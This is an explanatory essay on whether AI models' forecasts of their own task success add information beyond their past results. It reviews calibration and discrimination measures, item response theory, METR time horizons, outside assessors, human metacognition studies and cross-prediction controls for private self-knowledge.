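# Do AI systems know more about their own future performance than their track record reveals?

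## What counts as knowing more than the record shows?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can estimate their chance of succeeding at a task before they attempt it. Researchers first studied these estimates on factual questions, and have since studied them on programming, research mathematics and long tasks that a model carries out alone. People who give work to AI systems want to know in advance which tasks will fail, and they could ask the model that will do the work. They can also make a forecast from the model's past results, if they have kept them. In that case, the model's estimate is useful only if it adds information that those results don't provide.

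*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer with a fault in a login service. Before she passes the repair to a coding agent (a language model that reads files, edits code and runs programs by itself), she asks it how likely the repair is to work. The agent estimates 72%, citing an error message that points to the cause and a fix that follows patterns already in the code. The repair fails. One failure proves very little, since repairs with a true 72% chance of success should still fail 28 times in 100. The agent's past work is better evidence. Kaddour and colleagues ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software, and the models completed 35%, 27% and 22% of them.

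Suppose her agent is the one that succeeds 35% of the time. It might have answered 72% because something about this bug makes it easier than most for this agent, in which case she should raise her estimate. But it might just as well give an answer close to 72% for every bug, and then she should ignore it.

The 72% is a self-forecast, the probability of success that a model states before attempting a task. The model's results on the 100 tasks are its track record. The 35% is a base rate, the share of successes in a class of past tasks, used as the forecast for the next task of that class.

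### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A calibrated model completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts into bands by probability and averages the gaps between each band's average forecast and its success rate, weighting each band by its number of forecasts.

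Calibration is easy to achieve. An agent with a 35% success rate is perfectly calibrated if it predicts a 35% chance of success on every bug, even though those predictions don't distinguish the bugs it will fix from the ones it won't. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always repeats the base rate has zero calibration error, the same as an oracle that gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

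The repeated 35% lacks discrimination, the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that gave 60% to every task it went on to complete and 59% to every other task would have an AUROC of 1, even though its percentages would be useless if taken literally.

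A model can have one of these two properties while largely lacking the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then had it attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Still, it tended to give higher forecasts to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.714).

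The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the task succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The mathematics model did worse than that, scoring 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual estimate.

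*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a result of Murphy's from 1973 that shows where a score comes from:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so it is the same for every forecaster on the same tasks. It equals the Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast. Resolution is the spread in actual success rates between tasks that received different forecasts. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty, and a decent ranking doesn't guarantee that. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), two leading models ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better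 than a base-rate forecaster's.

An agent's Brier score can fall because the agent has learned its base rate of success, which its owner could have looked up. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training lowered a small agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, against a success rate of 0.057 per step. Calibration error and Brier score both fell, and much of the fall came from the agent learning this base rate.

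### What the forecast adds

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are small fixes, of which it has completed 80% in the past, and half are larger changes, of which it has completed 30%. Model A forecasts 80% for every small fix and 30% for every larger change. Its forecasts are calibrated, with a Brier score of ½(0.8 × 0.2) + ½(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.185 and an AUROC of 0.75, higher than the mathematics model's. But they add nothing to the record, because anyone with the record could have made the same forecasts.

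Model B has the same record but splits each type of task in two. It predicts a 95% chance of success for half of the small fixes and 65% for the rest, and 50% for half of the larger changes and 10% for the rest. These predictions match the true success rates. Its Brier score is ¼(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.154, which is 0.031 lower than Model A's. That difference is Model B's contribution.

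Suppose a Model C sorts the tasks exactly as B does but is very overconfident, forecasting 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% for the same four groups. Taken at face value, its forecasts are worse than a coin flip. But an owner who has watched it for a while will have learned that it succeeds at only 10% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Once she corrects all its forecasts in this way, she has all the information B could have given her.

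| Forecaster | Small fixes | Larger changes | Brier score alone | AUROC alone | Brier score of record and forecast combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 55% | 55% | 0.248 | 0.50 | 0.185 |
| Model A | 80% | 30% | 0.185 | 0.75 | 0.185 |
| Model B | 95% or 65% | 50% or 10% | 0.154 | 0.84 | 0.154 |
| Model C | 99% or 95% | 90% or 80% | 0.339 | 0.84 | 0.154 |

Only the last column answers the engineer's question. To put it formally, let Y be success or failure, S the self-forecast, X the task as outsiders see it, and H the records. The self-forecast carries private self-knowledge if it still helps to predict Y once X and H are known:

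I(Y; S | X, H) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning S reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has X and H. It is zero for Model A and about 0.13 bits per task for Models B and C, where the record leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) ask the same question about human experts. They say that an expert adds nothing if the expert's forecast and the outcome are independent given the data available to an algorithm. They applied this test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked, presumably from sources such as talking to the patient. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed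 this, and it can also miss information in a model's forecasts of its own performance that its track record lacks.

The practical test is to build two predictors, one using only the outside information and one that also uses the self-forecast, and compare their errors on tasks not used to build them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this procedure in *Conditional probing* to measure what the inner layers of a language model contain beyond the identity of each word. They combine the two sources instead of scoring each alone and subtracting, because subtraction penalises a signal for lacking information the baseline already supplies.

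The outside predictor has to be good, or public facts will be mistaken for the model's own knowledge. If the engineer knew only that her agent completes 55% of its tasks overall, Model A would appear to improve her Brier score by 0.063, twice the real contribution of Model B, just because its predictions reflect the fact that small fixes are easier.

### Private from whom?

An outsider is any person, statistical model or other AI system that predicts a model's results without access to that model's internal states. Outsiders differ a good deal in what they know, so the same forecast can add information for some of them but not others.

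The least informed outsider has only the model's own track record, from which it can estimate a base rate, perhaps one for each type of task. Model B predicts its own performance more accurately than this outsider does.

A better-equipped outsider also reads the exact task and knows how other models did on it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The small fixes that Model B marks down to 65% may be the ones with vague bug reports, or the ones that other models also fail. If so, this outsider can mark them down too, and B's estimates add less or nothing. Researchers can also train a separate predictor, called an assessor, on a model's past results to estimate its success on individual new tasks.

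On some tests, there may be little for a model to know about itself that outsiders couldn't learn from other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's measured behaviour is not shared with other models. The share was about 4% on a test of capability across academic subjects, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. It was as high as 97% on tests of whether agents follow policies. Blandfort and Pawar treat these figures as upper bounds and trust them more for ranking the tests than as exact quantities. Still, a model that fails to predict its own results better than outsiders do on the capability test had little opportunity to do so.

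The third outside observer has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. This observer can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict success before the model starts answering, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does. Probes often predict success better than the model's own statements. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested open models and found that the best probes on activations from before the answer had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the stated forecasts. So a model can contain information about its future success that its own forecast doesn't reflect, and evidence from probes doesn't necessarily show what a model can report.

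The weights also expose a problem in the formula. A fixed model computes its self-forecast from the text of the task, plus at most some random noise. Someone who had the full text, knew the model exactly and could do unlimited computation would learn nothing from S, so the mutual information would be zero for every model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe the same difficulty with encrypted messages, which in classical information theory contain as much information for an interceptor as the plain text does. They propose counting only the information that a given class of predictors can use. On this reading, the two-predictor test measures the quantity that matters, which is how much S helps an observer with realistic resources, and is more than a rough approximation of the formula.

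Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say that a model has privileged access to an internal state if it can find out about that state more reliably than a third party could with equal or less computation. They compare a weaker notion of introspection to a patient who wakes up, reads the thermometer that someone else has used on him, and correctly reports that he has a fever. Anyone in the room could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

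Researchers usually call private self-knowledge "privileged access" or "privileged knowledge", but different papers compare the model with different outside observers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares the model with analysts who see only its behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues compare a model's activations with those of other models reading the same question. A claim that a model has private knowledge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the outside observer.

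### Before the attempt and after the answer

Much of the research on model confidence measures it after the model has answered, which is different from forecasting success beforehand. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) write the forecast as P(correct | question) and the confidence after answering as P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). The forecast is a success rate over all the answers the model might give. If the model solves a problem in six tries out of ten, the best possible forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Confidence after answering concerns one particular answer, so it can reasonably be close to 0 or 100%.

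Models can sometimes predict their success much better after seeing their own answer. On mathematics questions, Kale measured an average AUROC of 0.61 for two commercial models before they answered and 0.77 afterwards. But in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, forecasts made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished code for all three models, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

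When a model gives its confidence after answering, a fair comparison requires that the outsider see the answer too. A stronger model may then spot a mistake simply because it knows the right answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated their comparison of two models with the answers removed.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, so their forecasts may not come before their attempts. Asked for a forecast on a short programming task, such a model may solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then give its confidence in the solution. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the reasoning budget to zero on short tasks so that the models would make their forecasts first.

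## How well can outsiders predict a model's success?

The simplest outside forecast is the model's overall success rate, which was 35% for the engineer's agent. That figure is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for 35 successes in 100 attempts is about 26% to 45%. A bigger problem is that it gives every task the same forecast.

Separate success rates for each type of task predict better than a single overall rate. In the example of small fixes and larger changes, they lowered the Brier score from 0.248 to 0.185. But splitting tasks into more types leaves fewer past results for each. If the agent has completed three of ten database migrations, the interval for its chance of completing the next one runs from 11% to 60%. If every task is its own type, there are no past results to use. Stronger methods avoid this problem by using information from other models that attempted the same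 task or from similar tasks.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

P(success) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance at difficulty 0 and a 50% chance at difficulty 2. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks. A task that even strong models fail gets a high difficulty.

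The Rasch model forecasts an AI model's success on a task from the model's overall ability and the task's difficulty, which is estimated from other models' results. It assumes that a stronger model has a better chance on every task, but that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for all models. The forecast therefore can't reflect a weakness that only one model has, and a model's private knowledge of such a weakness could improve on it.

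The method also works only for tasks that someone has already attempted. The forecaster has to estimate a new task's difficulty from something else.

### Task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, uses the time that a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve for each agent:

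log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

This is close to the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose an agent's curve gives it an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 50% on four-hour tasks. Its odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over two doublings of length, so each doubling halves them. The curve then predicts a 33% chance on an eight-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour one.

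METR's older task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America describes these additions in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Task length predicts success well when tasks range from very short to very long, but poorly among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's curve, which predicts success from length alone, gives all of these tasks roughly a 50% chance, for a Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who knew which third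 each task belonged to would score about 0.08, if GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that success depends on more than a task's length, using METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If length alone determined the chance of success, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same result for about 60% of system-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%. Some tasks are harder than their length suggests for every system, and outsiders can learn this from other systems' results. Others may be hard for one particular system. The 83% figure doesn't separate these two causes, and only the second leaves room for a system to know more than a well-informed outsider.

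Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length has little effect on how hard they are for AI systems. Curves that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did.

Using the curve also requires knowing how long a person would take on the task. For 29% of its tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate because it lacks enough valid timed attempts, and an engineer with a new bug has only her own guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. For the agent with the four-hour horizon, the forecast chance of success on a four-hour task would then be anywhere from 30% to 70%, unless the owner's time estimates had the same error.

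### Predicting from the task itself

An assessor uses the content of the task, so it can give different forecasts for two tasks of the same length, but it needs many past results from the model it predicts. In 2024, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo proposed a method that needs fewer results from the new model in *100 instances is all you need*. They trained one assessor on the results of many earlier models. To predict a new model's success, the assessor used that model's results on a small set of reference questions. On questions like those used in training, it did about as well as an assessor trained on the new model's full results. Every method they used predicted less well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

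Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to solve this by describing questions by their demands instead of their wording. They wrote 18 rubrics, each grading one demand from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two grade how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. They also gave each question a nineteenth score for how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance. For example, the well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

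A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Fifteen language models, from the weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, answered them. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict from the 19 numbers whether that model would answer a question correctly. They compared this assessor with a second forest, which used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small language model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions.

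| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The figures are average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models. For the first column, the assessors trained on other questions from the same tasks. For the other two, Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The assessor that used demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but clearly better on new benchmarks. The forest that used the words did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. The demand-based forecasts were well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

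Microsoft's *ADeLe* summarizes the study, which has since appeared in *Nature*, and reports that its forecasts are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. But in the study's 2025 version, 0.88 is the AUROC for forecasts about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the share of forecasts that were right.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5 on single questions. Some of the improvement from 0.5 to 0.84 must come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which a table of past success rates for the 63 tasks could also do. The results on new tasks and new benchmarks are more impressive because the table would have no entries for them.

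### Predicting coding agents

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built outside predictors for the kind of work the engineer gives her agent. They used public results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro; the easier SWE-bench Verified; GSO, where the agent must make programs run faster; and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it works through a command line.

They first estimated agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties with the Rasch formula. Then they trained a linear model to predict a task's difficulty from a language model's numerical representation of the task and the task's ratings on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. To forecast an agent's success on a new task, they put the task's predicted difficulty and the agent's estimated ability into the Rasch formula.

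They compared these forecasts with a naive baseline (the agent's average success rate on the training tasks) and an "oracle" (a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted). The oracle is an upper limit for methods of this kind. The table gives AUROCs on held-out tasks, and the second row uses only the 15 ratings.

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
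|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average (naive baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| All task material | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| All results (oracle) | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The naive baseline's AUROC is well above 0.5 here because the test pools strong and weak agents, so a forecaster can score above chance just by knowing which agents are strong. For any single agent, the same baseline would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. These numbers are therefore not comparable with the AUROC of one model's self-forecasts. An AUROC of 0.75 for self-forecasts could reflect better or worse prediction than the 0.763 in the table.

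The figure in the third row is also too high for the engineer, because "all task material" includes the tests that will judge the work and a correct solution, and she has neither when she reports a bug. With only the problem statement, the predictor beat the baseline by about 0.06 or 0.07 on three benchmarks and did not beat it on GSO. She does have the existing code, which also helped on some benchmarks, so a realistic figure for her is between those in the second and third rows.

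Information about how other agents did on the same task closes most of the remaining gap to the oracle. In a separate test, Ge and colleagues predicted the results of new pairings of a language model with a scaffold, the software that supplies an agent's tools and standing instructions. They had results for each model and each scaffold in other pairings. Using only the share of other agents that had solved each task gave AUROCs of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.839 on Terminal-Bench. Adding the estimated abilities of the model and the scaffold raised these to 0.930 and 0.923, close to the oracle.

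So the best outside forecasts are very good when many other agents have attempted the same task, which is common on public benchmarks but rare in ordinary work. Nobody else has tried to repair the engineer's login service, for example. She could pay several other agents to try, but if one succeeded, she would no longer need the forecast.

### Where outside forecasts fail

Outside forecasts get worse on new kinds of task, and in Zhou and colleagues' study the drop was largest for reasoning models. The AUROC for o1, the most accurate of the fifteen models, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the training questions and too few questions that the best models get wrong. They expect broader coverage to fix much of this, but haven't shown that it does.

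Ge and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained predictors on three coding benchmarks and tested them on a fourth. Their best predictor scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. A naive baseline scored 0.571 and 0.637, and the oracle scored about 0.91. They recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

Time horizons don't transfer well between types of task either. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans needed to answer questions about videos had little correlation with AI success. METR's core tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. According to Newsroom America, METR's newest report included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, a result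 that a success curve fitted to programming tasks would not have predicted.

The difference may be just as large for ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published for their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. Naam criticizes forecasts of fast AI progress, and the extrapolation adds error, but ratios that large are hard to attribute to noise.

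Even a modest change in the tasks can alter the estimates. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed and many of the tasks were the same.

A new model has little or no record of its own, so a forecaster has to start from its predecessors, and a trend fitted to older models can be a poor guide to the next release. Cotra (2026) describes an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she used the trend to predict that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low.

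Testing a new model improves predictions only gradually. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test it. If the model's odds of success halved each time task length doubled, as in the earlier example, its chance of completing a twelve-hour task could be anywhere from 31% to 85%.

Well-chosen tests can reduce the testing needed to predict a system's success. Ge and colleagues estimated the ability of a new combination of model and scaffold from the known abilities of each, before the combination had attempted any tasks. The average error was 0.79 units, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 69% or 31%. Random testing took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer made a difference.

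This works only if other agents have already used both parts. Ge and colleagues add the two abilities together:

P(success) = sigmoid(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)

Ge and colleagues left out of their tests any agent with a new language model or a scaffold that no agent in the records had used, because neither would have an ability score. An owner who gives her agent a new search tool or rewrites its standing instructions has technically created a new scaffold. If the change adds one unit of ability, the agent will succeed 73% of the time on tasks where it used to succeed half the time, and its old record will underestimate its success rate until she has collected enough new results. Ge and colleagues also warn that simply adding the model's and scaffold's ability scores may stop working as developers train models to work with particular scaffolds.

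Self-knowledge would be most useful when a model is newly released or has new tools. Outside forecasts are much weaker than usual then, while the model can give its own forecast straight away, based on the actual task and its current instructions. But a new model also has no record of past forecasts, so its owner can't correct for overconfidence as she could with Model C. Until she has seen some results, she would do better to use its forecasts to decide which tasks to hand over first than to take the percentages literally.

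## How can private self-knowledge be told apart from public information?

Psychologists had to separate private self-knowledge from public information in people before anyone studied the problem in AI. A student who predicts that she will recognize the capital of Chile on a multiple-choice test may be drawing on her own faint memory of it, or she may just think that most people would recognize it. In the second case, anyone could have made the same prediction about her.

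In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) separated these possibilities with 168 undergraduates. Each student answered general-knowledge questions until they had missed at least 12. The students then ranked the missed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognize the answers, and took a memory test on them. The researchers compared each student's ranking with two outside rankings of the same questions. One used the share of other people who had recalled each answer, which is the question's base rate. The other used the average feeling of knowing among other people who had also missed the question.

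Their accuracy measure converts to a score close to AUROC that leaves out ties. The base rate scored 0.69, the student's own ranking 0.64, and other people's feelings 0.56. Someone who already had the base rates might therefore see no point in asking the student.

But Nelson and colleagues also looked at pairs of questions that were about equally hard for other people. The students' own rankings scored 0.67 on these pairs, well above 0.5, so the students knew something that the base rate didn't reflect. The base rate scored only 0.54, but its score was bound to be low because the researchers had picked pairs on which it barely differed. On pairs that a student had ranked equal, the base rate scored 0.64, so the best forecast would have used both the student's rankings and the base rate.

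### What the observer gets to see

An observer can pick up much of what a person knows by watching them. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 participants predicted which missed answers they would recognize. Observers who had watched them try to answer predicted less accurately than the participants themselves, but more accurately than judges who knew almost nothing about them. Both the participants' and the observers' predictions were related to visible signs, such as how long a participant took to give up and how plausible a wrong answer was.

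Sometimes people who see a learner's record can predict the learner's performance as well as the learner can. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, describe an experiment by Vesonder and Voss in which learners studied sentences and predicted which ones they would recall. Listeners and observers also predicted the learners' recall, but only the listeners heard the learners' attempts, while the observers heard noise. All three groups predicted equally well in the first round. In later rounds the learners beat the observers but not the listeners, so their advantage over the observers came from the record of earlier attempts. But in a study by Serra and Ariel, also in the review, learners predicted the second test better than observers did, even though both groups had seen the learners' first test results.

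A comparison can also go wrong when observers see people's own predictions before making theirs. This happened in a study of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish a computer assignment. The students predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while observers predicted 8.5. The students' optimism and the observers' pessimism are errors of calibration. The students' predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.60, and those of three groups of observers at 0.51 to 0.64. Because the observers had seen the students' predictions, they had access to any private information in them, so the similar correlations are only weak evidence that the students had none.

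The Psychologist describes a voting study with a similar ambiguity. Peers who received five pieces of information about a person's view of the election predicted that person's voting almost as well (a correlation of 0.48) as people predicted their own (0.51). Outsiders may need very little information, or those five pieces may have contained most of what the voter knew.

People can also learn how a task is going while they are doing it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 prediction markets in which people let others bet on their personal goals. People reached the outcomes they had named 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, so observers were too optimistic, contrary to what earlier research would suggest. The person's own trades supplied 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for people who had opened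 markets about outside events. Much of that correction came late, however, when people may have been trading on their progress. Someone who planned to visit the gym three times this week and hasn't gone by Saturday has private information of this kind. A coding agent halfway through a repair also has information about its progress, so its estimate is no longer a self-forecast.

### Training two models on the same data

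With AI models, researchers can control what the outsider knows much more tightly. In cross-prediction, a second model predicts the first model's results from the same information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common version, which it traces to Binder and colleagues. Researchers collect data on model A's behaviour and train both A and model B on it. Both then predict A's behaviour in new cases. If A predicts better, it may have used something about itself that the data didn't contain.

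It may also just be the better predictor. A strong model often knows the answers to the questions that it is making forecasts about, and that helps it forecast anyone's results. The remedy is to run the test in both directions. Suppose a strong and a weak model each predict both sets of results, with these (invented) AUROCs:

| Predictor | Strong model's results | Weak model's results |
|---|---|---|
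| Strong model | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Weak model | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The strong model is better than the weak one at predicting both models, by 0.07 for itself and 0.05 for the weak model, so its lead in the first column alone isn't enough to show private self-knowledge. The average advantage of predicting oneself is only ((0.75 − 0.68) + (0.67 − 0.72)) / 2 = 0.01.

This calculation removes the effect of general skill if the strong model's skill helps it equally with both targets. That may not be true, so comparing models of similar strength is also useful. Xiao and colleagues included a pair of models with the same number of layers and layer width, which should respond similarly to training.

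Blandfort and Pawar point out that whether an agent makes a forbidden tool call depends only on what the agent does, but whether it passes an exam also depends on the answer key. A model could know exactly which answer it will give without knowing whether it is right. If it then fails to predict its score, it may lack knowledge of chemistry, for example, rather than knowledge of itself.

Training makes both negative and positive results harder to interpret. It might obscure self-knowledge that the original model had, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five models as predictors of one another without any training. A positive result shows that a model can learn to use private information, but not that its forecasts contained any before training. Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict, so researchers have to measure that behaviour again afterwards. Otherwise,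 they may be scoring the model's predictions against how it behaved before training.

### Changing the reader, the subject or the speaker

Researchers can test for private self-knowledge without training a model. They give the model its own track record, ask it to predict its results on other tasks, and give an outside analyst the same record and task. Blandfort and Pawar used a fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the analyst and told it which model it was profiling. If the model predicts its own results better than the analyst does, that suggests it has information beyond the record. If it predicts them worse, it may still have some private knowledge but be less skilled than the analyst at reading statistics. It also helps to give the model another model's record. If it predicts equally well from both, its accuracy comes from reading records.

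The generic-subject control keeps the predictor and the information fixed and changes only the question. The engineer could ask her agent, "Will you be able to fix this bug?" and, in a separate conversation, "Would a capable coding agent be able to fix this bug?" If the answers to the first question don't predict the agent's results any better than the answers to the second, the first answers probably reflect general knowledge about bugs and AI agents.

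This control can miss real self-knowledge in two ways. First, a model asked about itself may respond with modesty, flattery or a flat denial, and if it answers 0% every time, its answers give no ranking, whatever information it has. Second, a model might answer the general question by treating itself as a typical AI agent. Both answers would then contain the same private information, so comparing them would show no difference.

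Researchers can also ask several models about themselves and check whether model A's answers fit A's behaviour better than model B's answers do. Or they can check whether A's answers fit A's behaviour better than they fit B's. If A's answers describe B just as accurately, they are not specific to A.

A swap is unfair if it compares A's own answers with the average of many other models' answers. Averaging removes much of the random noise, and this alone can make the average look better informed. Suppose half of the variation in each model's answers is noise, unrelated to the noise in the others' answers, and each model's answers, including A's own, correlate with A's behaviour at 0.30. The average of nine other models' answers would correlate at 0.40, even though none of the nine predicts A's behaviour better than A does.

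*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the swap to explanations. A model explains an answer it has given, and other models use the explanation to predict what it will do in related cases. The researchers then replace the explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer, so that both explanations support the same conclusion. If the first model's own explanation leads to better predictions, it may contain information that was unavailable to the other model.

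### Similarity without introspection

The replacement explanations in that study came from models outside the original model's family, which leaves open whether a closely related model might have explained the answer equally well. A model resembles itself more than any other model in its training, the gaps in its knowledge and its habits in reading a question. Its description of what "one" would do will therefore tend to match what it does, even if it hasn't consulted its internal states at all.

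Song and colleagues controlled for similarity between models in a study of temperature, the setting that determines how random a model's word choices are. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The same model, in a new conversation, also judged the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. The weights are identical in both cases, so similarity can't explain any difference in accuracy. If the model is more accurate in the conversation where it wrote the sentence, it must be using something left over from the writing.

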